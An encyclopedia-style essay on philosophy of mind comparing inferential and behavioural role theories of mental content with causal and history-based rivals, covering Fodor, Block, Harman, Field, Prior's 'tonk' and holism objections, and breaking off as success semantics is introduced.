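# Functional role theories of representation and their history-based rivals

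## What a theory of representation has to explain

On a functional role theory of representation, what an internal state represents depends on its role in a larger system: which other states lead to it, which states it leads to, and what behaviour it produces. On the rival, history-based theories, it depends on the past, usually on natural selection or learning. Philosophers worked out both kinds of theory mainly from the 1970s onward, but the modern discussion usually starts from the Austrian psychologist Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that what makes a phenomenon mental is its direction toward an object, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts. A thought can be about a cab, for example. A theory of representation has to explain how this is possible, given that brains are physical things and most physical things, such as rocks and rivers, are not about anything. Shea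 (2018) wrote in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that no theory of how mental representations get their meaning had won wide acceptance.

### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

The best-known example in this literature is a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's field of view, cells in its visual system fire and trigger a snap of the tongue. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a study from 1959, shows how crude this mechanism is. A frog will leap at any object the size of an insect or a worm if it moves like one, including dangled meat, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. A human example is a person who glances at a table and comes to believe that there is water in the glass. If she is thirsty, she reaches for it. She may also reach for it to rinse her sleeve if she has just spilled ink on it.

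The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. In the frog, it is the firing of certain cells, and in the person, it is some pattern in her brain that nobody can yet identify. The content is what the state represents. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan ties content to the condition under which a state represents accurately, which for a belief is the condition under which it is true. The belief about the glass is true if and only if the glass has water in it.

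Egan illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. A machine adds if there is a mapping from its physical states to numbers such that the states for *n* and *m* together cause the state for *n* + *m*. Suppose that states *p*₁ and *p*₂ cause state *p*₃. An observer can read *p*₁ as 2, *p*₂ as 3 and *p*₃ as 5. The physical states are the vehicles, and they alone cause what the machine does. The numbers are the contents. But the causal relations allow more than one reading. The observer could double every number, reading *p*₁ as 4, *p*₂ as 6 and *p*₃ as 10, and the machine would still add, because 2*n* + 2*m* = 2(*n* + *m*). Anyone who thinks that *p*₁ stands for 2 rather than 4 therefore has to point to some further fact.

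A state misrepresents when its content does not match how things are. If the glass holds vodka, the person's belief is false, but it is still a belief about water. The possibility of misrepresentation separates representation from a weaker relation that philosophers call natural meaning. Smoke means fire in this sense only if there is a fire, and if a child turns out not to have measles, her spots never meant measles. The sentence "she has measles", by contrast, keeps its meaning when it is false, and beliefs keep their content in the same way.

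Descriptive states can be true or false. Directive states, such as desires and intentions, also have contents, but these are satisfied or unsatisfied by events. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that philosophers have neglected directive states, and she allows that one state can be both descriptive and directive. The frog's signal may well be both, since it carries information about the scene and also triggers the tongue strike.

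### Five tests

Not every brain state represents something, so a theory of representation has to explain which ones do. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) calls this the job-description challenge, which is to explain how a physical state serves as a representation in the system that contains it. He complains that philosophers have mistaken theories of content for complete theories of representation, when a theory of content assumes that a state represents and explains only what it represents. On his view, a state that merely responds to a stimulus and then influences something downstream is a relay rather than a representation. The frog's signal, the field's favourite example of a representation, looks very much like a relay. Other philosophers think he dismisses such states too quickly. Ward cites Rupert, who counts detectors as representations when they are part of a cognitive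 system, so it remains open whether the frog's signal represents anything.

Ramsey worries that a loose definition of representation will let in nearly everything. If a state represented whatever it reliably correlates with, a person's heart rate would represent her excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*. An immune system would represent infections. A definition based only on effects can be just as loose. The heart's contractions reliably send oxygen round the body, but Ward finds it strange to say that they represent a command to do so. A definition can also be too strict if it excludes states, such as memories, that anyone would count as representations. Baker and colleagues think the loose notion still has a use, since machine learning researchers study the mathematical properties of a network's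 inner layers under the name "representations" without settling whether the layers represent in any richer sense. But the loose notion explains very little about what is special about minds.

A theory also has to assign reasonably definite contents. The frog's signal could represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing, and Egan observes that defenders of teleosemantics, the main history-based theory, have at various times proposed all three. A related difficulty is explaining how a state can represent a distant object. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, not the light that reaches her eye or the pattern on her retina, though both lie on the causal path and correlate with her visual state. Otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), she would not try to walk over and sit down.

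Until a theorist settles what a state represents, there is no fact about whether it is mistaken. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its signal represents food, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing. On the simplest theory, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state represents Fs if and only if Fs always cause it. If vodka causes the belief about the glass, the belief's content becomes *water or vodka*, and the belief comes out true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Covariance II* raises another difficulty, which is that not all cats cause the mental symbol for cats, since many go unnoticed.

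Measuring correlation more carefully still does not explain misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues compare a person with normal sight and a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eye. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. Her internal states carry exactly as much information about the scene as the other person's do, so a lack of information cannot be what makes them wrong.

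A theory of representation also has to say how content helps explain behaviour. People often explain what someone does by citing content, as when they say that she reached for the glass because she was thirsty and believed there was water in it. The same explanation applies to other thirsty people whose brains differ from hers in detail, and it also makes sense of her grimace when the glass turns out to hold vodka. But the vehicle causes her movement, and a complete account of her neurons and muscles would seem to leave nothing for content to explain. Ramsey requires that content be relevant to how the system uses the state. Egan thinks that a computational theory can explain an organism's success and failure without mentioning everyday content. She treats such content as a gloss that scientists add to connect their mathematics with the ability they set out to explain, and she thinks the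 content they assign depends on their purposes. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that a state in the frog represents *fly*, while someone who studies how its eye works may say that the same state represents *small dark moving thing*.

Most philosophers in the debate would regard that as giving up, because they want a naturalistic theory, one that states what fixes content without appealing to meaning, reference or anyone's intentions. Fodor's slogan, which Egan quotes, was "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." If a theorist's interests help to fix the frog's content, the theory depends on the theorist's own contentful states, which still have to be explained.

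### Where to look for what fixes content

Philosophers have mainly tried to explain how a state represents something by appealing to what causes or correlates with the state now, to its history, or to what it does.

Dennis Stampe opened the recent discussion of causes in 1977, starting from the failure of an older idea, that representations resemble what they represent. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as much, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske replaced simple causation with a relation he called indication. In a later formulation, a state R indicates a condition C when C obtains and the probability of C given R is one, as long as certain background conditions hold. This definition rules out false indication, so Dretske needed something else to allow for error.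 In 1981 he used a learning period. If only cats cause the state while the subject is learning, the state comes to mean *cat*, and if a rat triggers it later on a dark night, the state misrepresents the rat as a cat.

Fodor's theory makes a state's meaning depend only on present facts. A state means *water* if it is a law that water causes the state, and if anything else that causes it does so only because water does. Vodka, for example, causes the state because people mistake it for water. Vodka would stop causing the state if water did, but water would still cause it if vodka stopped. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and he insisted that it hold at a single time, whatever the order in which the causal links arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses Pavlov's dogs to explain why. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food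 did so first. If the order of learning counted, the theory would imply that the dog's salivation means *food*, but salivation is not a thought about anything.

Current-cause theories therefore differ from history-based ones, though writers often group them together because both tie content to things outside the head. On Fodor's account, two systems that obey the same causal laws today have states with the same contents, whatever their histories. Dretske's 1981 theory is a mixed case, because its core relation holds in the present but the learning period makes content depend on what caused the state in the past.

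History-based theorists such as Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander hold that content depends on functions in the biologist's sense, roughly the effects for which selection or learning preserved a trait. Dretske joined them in 1986. On Millikan's version, the frog's signal represents food because the mechanism survived by getting earlier frogs fed, which happened when they snapped at a signal that coincided with food. Use matters a great deal in her theory, which considers the systems that respond to a signal as well as those that produce it, but only the uses that helped ancestors count. This makes Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person, but with no past of its own, a hard case for her.

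Role theorists base a state's content on what the state is disposed to do now, rather than on its current causes or its history. These dispositions include what it would do if the stimuli or the system's other states were different. The belief about the glass follows from seeing someone fill it at the tap, supports the conclusion that tipping the glass will wet the table, and combines with thirst to produce drinking. On this view, any state with that role has the same content. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) traces the contemporary view to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field, and lists himself, Brian Loar, Colin McGinn, Christopher Peacocke and Paul Horwich among its other proponents.

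The borders between these theories are not completely sharp. A role may stop at the body's surface, or it may include things outside the body, such as water and its effects on the person. Block notes that on the broader view, causal and teleological accounts of reference can serve as partial descriptions of roles. Including a causal account is harmless, since the link to water is only one part of the role and does not fix content alone. Including a teleological account produces a hybrid, because content then depends partly on history. Some theorists also still defend resemblance, comparing inner states to maps whose structure matches the terrain. But any structure matches a great many things, and Egan points out that resemblance runs in both directions while representation does not, so a resemblance theory must also appeal to something like use.

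### Two kinds of functionalism

Role theories of content are easy to confuse with functionalism about mental states, which is better known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the view that what makes something a mental state of a particular type is the role it plays in its system, whatever its internal constitution. This is a view about kinds of mental state. A belief that there is water in the glass and a wish that there were water in the glass have the same content but differ in kind. For a functionalist, they differ in kind because they have different effects, since the belief leads a thirsty person to reach for the glass and the wish leads her to go to the tap.

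Functionalism about content tries to explain why a belief and a wish can both be about water. *Functionalism, Computationalism, and Mental Contents* (2004) defines it as the view that functional relations to inputs, outputs and other contents, and in some versions to things in the environment, constitute a mental content.

One can consistently accept either doctrine and reject the other. Someone may hold that a state is a belief because of its role, but that it concerns water because of a causal law of Fodor's sort or because of what selection favoured. Block describes a position of this kind, on which a state's role gives it some content but need not determine which content. Conversely, someone may hold that inferences determine the content *there is water in the glass*, but that believing differs from wishing in some way other than role, such as the type of neural tissue involved.

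The step from functionalism about belief and desire to a role theory of content requires the premise that mental states have their contents essentially, which the 2004 paper calls popular. If a belief could not have had a different content and still been the same state, then a role that makes it that state also determines what it is about. Without the premise, arguments for functionalism about belief and desire, however good, do not support a role theory of content. That theory needs its own arguments against the other two families.

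| Family | What fixes a state's content | Main defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Current-cause theories | What reliably causes the state or correlates with it now | Stampe; Dretske in 1981, with a learning period added; Fodor |
| History-based theories | Past selection, learning or contact with things | Millikan; Papineau; Neander; Dretske from 1986 |
| Role theories | The state's present relations to other states and to behaviour | Harman; Field; Block; Loar; McGinn; Peacocke; Horwich |

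## Content from inferential role

A belief about water has many causes and effects, and role theorists disagree over which of them matter to its content. The most developed view is that a belief is about water because of the inferences the thinker would make to and from it.

The idea owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. That remark is too broad as it stands, because hammers and the word "abracadabra" have uses but no meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* credits the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic theory that limits use to use in inference.

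### Building up a role

Sellars described three kinds of move that a competent speaker makes. She makes a language-entry move, from perception to language, when she sees a ripe tomato and says "that's red". She moves from sentence to sentence when she concludes that the tomato is coloured and that it isn't green. She makes a language-departure move, from language to action, when "I'll pick it now" leads her to pick it. Role theorists apply the same scheme to thought, with perception leading to thoughts, thoughts to further thoughts, and some thoughts to action. A thought's inferential role lies in its connections to other thoughts.

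Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves are. This matters because an inference is ordinarily a step from one content to another, and a theory that explained content by inference in that sense would be circular. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, avoids the circle by requiring role theorists to describe the moves purely as causes and effects. They start with everything that causes or would cause a vehicle, and everything it causes or would cause, and keep only the causal relations that take part in reasoning and deciding. Happy thoughts may be good for the immune system, and one person may reason faster than another, but neither fact bears on what anyone is thinking, so both are left out. Block compares this with the culinary role of herring, which includes how herring affect human dining but not whether they amuse penguins.

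His example of a finished description concerns an arrow symbol. Suppose a mind stores sentences in an inner code, including "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". If "Felix is a cat" also appears, the mind tends to add "Felix is an animal". If "Felix is not an animal" appears, it tends to add "Felix is not a cat". If it needs to determine whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for "Felix is a cat". Someone who couldn't read the code could still observe these tendencies from the shapes of the symbols. On a role theory, these tendencies make the arrow mean "if … then".

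A whole thought need not have a regular role of its own, as Gilbert Harman points out in a paper that opens the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. Hardly anyone has ever believed that she has bathed in Coca-Cola, so the belief has no established use. It gets its content from its concepts, which occur in many other thoughts.

"And" is the easiest concept to define in this way. A thinker has it if she can combine any two thoughts P and Q into a third, such that P and Q together immediately lead her to the third, and the third immediately leads her to each of them. Harman defines "not" by inconsistency between thoughts. Not-P is inconsistent with P, and anything else that is inconsistent with P immediately implies not-P. "Immediately" here means that a person who accepts the premises and considers the conclusion has a strong tendency to accept it too,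 unless she gives up a premise.

The tendency can fail even for "and". Imagine someone who accepts whatever she thinks is at least 90 per cent likely. She gives a probability of 0.92 to rain tomorrow and the same probability to the unrelated claim that her sister has passed an exam. The probability of both is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, so she accepts each claim but not the two together, though she plainly understands "and". Harman, who credits the difficulty to Scott Soames, answers that people do not decide what to accept by probability alone.

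Scientific terms need a more elaborate treatment because they come in groups. Block recalls that his first physics course introduced "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once. He learned how the new terms relate to one another and to some old ones, and how to get the right numbers, but he never learned definitions of them in words he already knew.

Force, mass and acceleration show how a joint definition can work. Acceleration can be defined in familiar terms as the rate at which velocity changes. Force and mass have no such definition, and it is hard to explain either without the other. But one can write down all the relations in which they stand: force equals mass times acceleration, two bodies that push on each other exert equal and opposite forces, and so on. Replacing "force" with X and "mass" with Y throughout gives a pattern that contains neither word. A thinker's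 concept is the concept of force if it fills the X place in the pattern, and the concept of mass if it fills the Y place.

A pattern of this kind may fit more than one assignment. If someone doubled every force and every mass, force would still equal mass times acceleration, just as the adding machine would still add if an observer doubled every number. Relations among the new terms alone would not rule out the doubled assignment, but links with older terms can. If part of the role of "mass" is that a certain lump of metal has a mass of one kilogram, the doubled assignment fails.

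### Field's definition

Hartry Field gave a precise definition of sameness of role in 1977. He assumed that belief comes in degrees, and he used conditional probability: P(A|C) is a thinker's degree of belief in A on the supposition that C. As Block reports the definition, two sentences A and B have the same role for a thinker if and only if

P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every sentence C.

Suppose a cook knows table salt well and dimly remembers "sodium chloride" from school as the name of some chemical. Let A be "table salt dissolves" and B be "sodium chloride dissolves". Her degrees of belief might look like this, using invented numbers.

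| Supposition C | Belief in A, given C | Belief in B, given C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| The table salt vanished into the soup | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| A chemist says that sodium chloride never dissolves | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Table salt is sodium chloride | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A single difference is enough to show that A and B have different roles for her, and the table has three. In the last row the numbers are equal because, on that supposition, the two sentences are either both true or both false. If she later becomes certain that table salt is sodium chloride, the numbers will be equal for every C that leaves her certain of this. Learning a fact of chemistry can therefore make two roles the same, or very nearly so, but it is odd to think that learning this fact also changes what she means by "table salt".

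Field's definition applies to only one thinker at a time, because P measures one person's degrees of belief and C ranges over the sentences of her own language. To compare the cook with a chemist, one would have to know which of the chemist's sentences corresponds to each C. But a corresponding sentence is presumably one with the same content, and sameness of content is what needed explaining. Matching sentences by spelling fails because British and American speakers use "bathroom" differently. Even with the right matching, two people's degrees of belief would hardly ever agree. If the chemist believes to degree 0.999 that table salt dissolves, and the cook believes it to degree 0.95, the sentence has a different role for each of them.

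The definition is also hard for a single thinker to satisfy. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence require about a billion (2³⁰) conditional probabilities, far more than anyone could keep track of, so the definition can at best describe an idealised reasoner. Dietz describes Field's roles as constraints on reasonable degrees of belief, and a standard constraint is that logical truths get the highest degree. But if they get it whatever C is, then all logical truths have the same role, including those that would take the cook years to prove. Block's further reservation is that adjusting degrees of belief to the evidence never produces a new hypothesis, and thinking of new hypotheses is surely part of reasoning.

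### Short arms and long arms

Block's own roles are short-armed. They begin where something stimulates the senses and end in bodily movements or the brain's commands for them. Harman's are long-armed and include the things that a person perceives and acts on. For Harman, the role of the concept *red* includes its use in perceiving red objects, and he also allows relations to things in the past and future. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "short-armed" more narrowly, for roles that leave out perception and action altogether.)

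Harman's "long-arm" roles, which include causal relations to things in the world, help with an objection from Fodor. Fodor imagined a theory on which the question "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means an instruction to find out whether a certain sentence occurs in a certain book in the New York Public Library. Following the instruction would connect the question only to more words, not to Napoleon. Harman can reply that the role of "Napoleon" includes the causal chain from the man to present uses of his name. Block limits roles to what happens inside the head and uses a separate theory of reference to connect the name to Napoleon, so his is a two-factor theory.

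Block doubts that the two versions really differ. Someone may overhear a conversation about Aristotle, misunderstand nearly all of it, and still be able to think about Aristotle afterwards. To allow for this, Harman would have to extend the role of her concept through the people she overheard, and the people they learned the name from, back to ancient Greece. The part of this role inside her skin is a short-armed role, and the part outside is what an ordinary causal theory of reference seems to describe. Block seems to be right that both versions use the same machinery. They still divide it up differently for duplicates, because two people with exactly matching brains always share their short-armed roles but can have different long-armed roles if they deal with different things.

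### What people infer and what they should infer

People also make bad inferences. After five reds in a row at roulette, many gamblers infer that black is due. On a dispositional version of the theory, a concept's role consists of the inferences a person would make in various circumstances. The gambler's mistake may then be part of what she means by "chance".

In Robert Brandom's normative version, content depends on the inferences that people may or ought to make. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can hold them to, and the assertion's content depends on what else it commits the speaker to and what would entitle the speaker to make it. The gambler's word "chance" can then have the same content as a statistician's, because the same inferences are correct for both, whatever inferences they actually make.

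But if correct inference explains content, something has to explain what makes an inference correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, normative theorists typically take some notion of correctness as basic, though they can add that communities set up the norms. Naturalists will ask how a community could do that before its members had thoughts with content. Dispositional theorists can instead idealise, which Block compares to the way the laws of free fall leave out friction. Even then, dispositions may not determine the right answers. This is the problem of rule-following, which concerns how any theory can account for error. Block calls inferential role semantics a framework rather than a theory, in part because its defenders haven't settled matters like this one.

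### The case for inferential role

One of the main arguments for the view goes back to Gottlob Frege, and the cook's two sentences illustrate it. Table salt and sodium chloride are the same stuff. If a term's content were simply what it refers to, the two sentences would have the same content, yet the cook can accept one and doubt the other without being irrational. A role theorist can say that the sentences differ in content because she reasons with them differently.

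This argument shows that the cook's two beliefs differ psychologically, but not that they differ in content. A current-cause theorist can put the difference in the vehicles and say that she has two inner symbols for one substance and hasn't connected them. To show that the contents differ, the role theorist must also claim that content is whatever explains why a rational person accepts one thing and doubts another. That claim has some appeal, because people often use content to explain behaviour. For example, the cook will happily put table salt on her eggs, but she would be alarmed to hear that someone had put sodium chloride on them.

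Another argument compares a person with a thermostat, which responds to heat just as reliably but which nobody thinks has the concept of heat. Sellars, Harman and Brandom all conclude that reliable responses are not enough for having a concept and that inference is also needed. Someone who has the concept *hot* can infer that a hot thing isn't cold and that it may burn her. The thermostat only switches the boiler off, and so resembles the relays that Ramsey refuses to count as representations.

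The thermostat is a good objection to the crude causal theory, but it shows at most that a thinker needs to make some inferences before she can have the concept of heat. Those inferences might be required for having any concepts at all, while a causal connection to heat makes this particular concept about heat. In *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, Cummins (1992) is sympathetic to role theorists' rejection of atomism, the view that a concept could have its content in isolation, but he thinks there is more to representational content than they can acknowledge.

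How people acquire concepts is probably better evidence for the view. Fodor once argued that a child who learns the word "chase" must form and test a hypothesis about its meaning, using concepts she already has. But attempts to define ordinary words in simpler ones have mostly failed (even "try to catch" doesn't quite work for "chase"), so she must already have the concept *chase*. By the same reasoning, *enzyme* and *transistor* would be innate. Block finds this unacceptable, since humans would have had to evolve concepts for electronics before electronics existed. On a role theory, the child doesn't need a definition. She acquires the concept when a new symbol comes to play the right part in her thinking, as "mass" does for a physics student.

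Block applies the same idea to the history of science. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and a modern chemist who wants to understand them has to learn some of their language, because no modern term has the role that "principle" had in their theory. Learning the word "phlogiston" is much harder to explain for a current-cause theorist, who can try to explain learning without roles by saying that a new symbol becomes causally connected with its object. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so it never caused anything.

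A role theory would also explain why there is a limit to how much irrationality we can attribute to someone. Suppose a translator's best guess is that a foreign word means "and", but its users regularly accept compound sentences formed with it while rejecting both parts. At some point the translator should conclude that the word means something else. According to Block, this is because nothing in the translator's own language has a role close enough to the foreign word's once the mismatch is large enough.

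### "Tonk"

In 1960 Arthur Prior tried to reduce the whole approach to absurdity. If a pair of rules is enough to give "and" its meaning, then it seems that any pair of rules should be enough to give a meaning to a new word. He introduced "tonk" with these two:

- From P, infer "P tonk Q".
- From "P tonk Q", infer Q.

The first rule works like a familiar rule for "or", and the second like one for "and". The first takes us from "grass is green" to "grass is green tonk grass is not green", and the second takes us from there to "grass is not green". The same two steps lead from any sentence to any other. The apparent moral, as Nuel Belnap put it in his reply, is that we must know what a word means before we can tell which inferences it supports, so those inferences can't give it its meaning.

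Belnap answered in 1962 that the rules for a new word must not let anyone derive a conclusion in the old vocabulary that they couldn't derive without those rules. Logicians call such an addition conservative. "And" is conservative, since someone who infers "P and Q" from P and Q, and then infers Q, had Q to begin with. "Tonk" is not, because it lets someone derive "grass is not green" from "grass is green", and that conclusion contains no new words and did not follow before. On Belnap's view, "tonk" therefore has no meaning, and it is not a counterexample. Role theorists never had to hold that every role confers a content. Block, for one, requires a role of an "appropriate" type.

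The restriction suits logic better than it suits other subjects. Newton's followers could use "force" and "mass" to work out where in the sky a planet would appear next month. They could state this conclusion in the old vocabulary but could not have derived it before. If conservativeness were a condition on having a meaning, "force" would seem to fail it. One could reply that Belnap's condition applies only to the rules that give "force" its meaning, not to the laws of nature that Newton stated with it. But the joint definition of force and mass relied on those laws.

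Slurs provide a different kind of example. Michael Dummett suggested in 1973 that the old slur "Boche" has two rules, one that leads from "he is German" to "he is Boche" and one that leads from "he is Boche" to "he is cruel". Together they lead from "German" to "cruel", so they are not conservative, yet the word has a meaning. Timothy Williamson points out that people who would never make either inference understand the word well enough to find it offensive. Either Dummett's rules don't fix its meaning, or a person can understand a word by knowing how other people reason with it. The second option makes sense for a word in a public language but is much harder to apply to a concept in one person's head.

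### Holism

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, are the best-known opponents of inferential role theories. Their argument from holism, as Block and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy present it, is roughly as follows.

1. A concept's inferential role fixes its content.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix a concept's content from those that merely reflect what the thinker happens to believe.
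3. So all of a concept's inferences help to fix its content.
4. Any two people differ in some of the inferences they would make with a concept, and so does one person before and after she learns something.
5. So no two people ever share a content, and nobody keeps the same one for long.

Suppose a zookeeper would infer "dangerous" from "tiger" but her small son, who knows tigers from picture books, would not. According to the argument, they have different concepts of a tiger. Since each of them also connects "tiger" with "animal", they have different concepts of an animal too, and the difference spreads to other connected concepts. If the son said that tigers aren't dangerous, he wouldn't be denying what his mother believes. Nor could a psychologist say that two people are both afraid of tigers. Fodor and Lepore conclude that the first premise is false. Some role theorists accept holism instead.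 Rapaport defends the view that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*.

The second premise comes from W. V. Quine. Philosophers traditionally distinguished analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on how the world is ("bachelors are untidy"). Quine argued that no statement is true by meaning alone, because experience could lead people to revise any statement.

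Even if he was right, step 3 does not follow from step 2. The lack of a principled line between bald men and other men does not imply that all men are bald. Without a principled line between inferences, each could still contribute to content to some degree, many of them hardly at all. It could even be that no inference contributes, if the first premise did not rule that out.

To reach step 3, Fodor and Lepore need to add that if two inferences have no relevant differences, then either both fix content or neither does. This addition is reasonable and makes the argument valid, but it also makes the second premise much stronger. The premise now has to mean that there is no relevant difference, even of degree, between inferring "animal" from "tiger" and inferring "dangerous" from it. Quine's argument shows only that a person could give up either inference. She might still give up one far more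 readily than the other, or one might explain much of her other reasoning about tigers while the other explains none of it.

Block adds that doubts about analyticity give no reason to prefer holism, the view that all inferences fix content, to the view that only some do. If any inference that fixes content is thereby analytic, a holist has to count every inference as analytic, including the one from "tiger" to "dangerous", so she needs the notion too. If an inference can fix content without being analytic, someone who thinks that only some inferences fix content doesn't need the notion. This argument seems correct, but a role theorist who thinks that only some inferences fix content still has to say which ones.

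### Brown cows

Fodor and Lepore's other argument concerns how thoughts are built from parts. People can understand sentences they have never encountered. Block notes that there are far more thinkable multiplication sums with twelve-digit numbers than there have been seconds since time began, and nobody could have learned to understand them one by one. The usual explanation is compositionality, which means that the contents of a thought's parts, together with their arrangement, determine the content of the whole.

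Suppose someone thinks that brown cows are dangerous, an example McCullagh quotes from Fodor and Lepore. She will infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a brown cow", but not from "this is brown" or "this is a cow". The inference is part of the role of "brown cow" but doesn't come from the separate roles of "brown" and "cow", so the roles of the parts do not determine the role of the whole. If the contents of the parts do determine the content of the whole, content cannot be inferential role. Fodor and Lepore (2001) later raised compositionality against Brandom as well, in *Brandom's Burdens*. On a normative version of the theory, the inference about brown cows may not count toward content if it is a bad one. But if brown cows really were dangerous, the inference would be good and the difficulty would return.

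A role theorist who thinks that only some inferences fix content can reply that the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is not one of them. Block thinks the objection begs the question against her by assuming that every inference counts. A holist accepts that assumption, so she needs a different reply. She can define the role of a word as a pair of sets: all the inferences to sentences that contain the word, and all the inferences from such sentences. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is then part of the roles of both "brown" and "cow", and the roles of the parts trivially determine the role of the whole.

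However, the holist's definition gives up what made compositionality attractive. A child would not fully know what "brown" meant until she knew how she reasoned about brown cows, brown bread and everything else that is brown, so she could not use her knowledge of "brown" to understand "brown cow" for the first time. Block accepts that the construction is not a theory of how people learn a language or understand sentences. McCullagh's more ambitious reply draws on Brandom's idea that one finds a word's role by substituting other words for it and seeing which inferences remain good. He argues that a theory of this kind can meet Fodor and Lepore's demand for compositionality and still account for their examples.

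### A new line, or mere similarity

Several role theorists have tried to separate the inferences that fix a word's meaning from other inferences without relying on truth by virtue of meaning. Christopher Peacocke picks out the inferences that a thinker finds primitively compelling, such as the step from "P and Q" to P, together with those that they generate. This works well for "and", but it is hard to say which inferences about tigers are primitively compelling. Paul Horwich looks instead for the basic regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. The zookeeper applies "tiger" to animals of a certain kind, and she has heard what such animals do to people. Together these facts explain why she infers that a tiger is dangerous, but her belief that tigers are dangerous does not explain why she applies the word to those animals. Horwich therefore has a reason to treat the two parts of her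 use differently, without requiring that anything be immune to revision.

Paul Boghossian argues that everyone who believes in meaning needs some version of the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, substituting one for the other turns "all bachelors are unmarried men" into "all unmarried men are unmarried men", which is a truth of logic. Anyone who denies that there are facts about which sentences can be transformed this way must also deny that there are facts about synonymy, and probably about meaning too. But the argument doesn't help to separate the inferences that determine the meaning of "tiger" from the rest, because "tiger" has no such synonym.

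An inferential role theory that revives the analytic/synthetic distinction must count enough inferences as analytic to distinguish words with different meanings. Block notes that if only the traditionally analytic inferences counted, "cat" and "dog" would have the same role, since one can infer "animal" from both. Including perception in the role would help, because cats and dogs look different.

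Physics presents a harder case. Newtonian physicists treated the formula for kinetic energy, half of mass times velocity squared, as close to a definition. Since Einstein, physicists have regarded it as an approximation that holds at low speeds, but they still talk about kinetic energy. Did they correct a mistake about kinetic energy, or did they give the term a new meaning? Block lists the general form of this question among those that role theorists have yet to answer. The question is awkward for them because it arises so clearly for the terms of mechanics, their favourite example of joint definition.

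Block himself suspects that a scientific account of meaning should replace the choice between "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. He compares this to how decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Suppose the zookeeper would infer "animal", "striped" and "dangerous" from "tiger", and her son "animal", "striped" and "friendly". They share two of four inferences, so on a crude count their concepts are fairly similar, and that may be all a psychologist needs to generalise about both of them.

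Whether similar concepts are enough to support a psychological generalisation depends on the generalisation. Suppose a mother and her son both believe that a tiger is coming up the path, but only the mother will lock the door. The ordinary explanation is that they have the same concept of a tiger but different beliefs about tigers. A theorist who allows only degrees of similarity between concepts can't easily say this, because she counts the difference in belief as a difference, however slight, in the concept.

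Fodor and Lepore's more basic objection is that similarity presupposes identity. To count the inference to "animal" as one that mother and son share, one must assume that "animal" means the same to both. If its meanings for them are only similar, one must first measure that similarity by comparing further inferences. Those inferences contain further concepts that raise the same problem, so the measuring can never start.

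One possible solution is to compare the two systems of concepts as wholes. A theorist would look for the pairing of the mother's concepts with the son's that preserves the most inferential connections, without deciding in advance which concept goes with which. Researchers face a related problem when they measure similarity between artificial networks. Several pairings may do equally well, as with the doubled forces and masses. Long-armed roles make this less likely, because mother and son apply some of their concepts to the same tomatoes, doors and animals, which limits how the remaining concepts can be paired.

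This gives the similarity theorist a reason to side with Harman or to borrow from a theory of reference. Block borrows from a theory of reference when he replies to another of Fodor's objections. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, associated water with none of the sights and sounds that most people do, but she could share their concept in the sense that hers was a concept of the same stuff. Similarly, the zookeeper and her son can disagree about whether tigers are dangerous because they are both thinking about tigers, even if their inferences only partly overlap.

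## Content from behavioural role

An inferential role theory needs something to connect a network of inferences to tigers and water rather than to other things that fit the same pattern. Action is a natural candidate, because an action's success usually depends on the world outside the thinker's head. Several theories therefore start from what a belief makes a person do, given what she wants.

### Success semantics

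The simplest of these theories goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1927 he considered a chicken that avoids caterpillars of a certain kind. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that we might call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte extended this suggestion to all beliefs in 1990, as Nanay explains in *Success semantics* (2012). On Whyte's theory, an action succeeds if it satisfies the desire behind it, and a belief's truth condition is the circumstance that would ensure that the actions it causes succeed, whatever desire it combines with.

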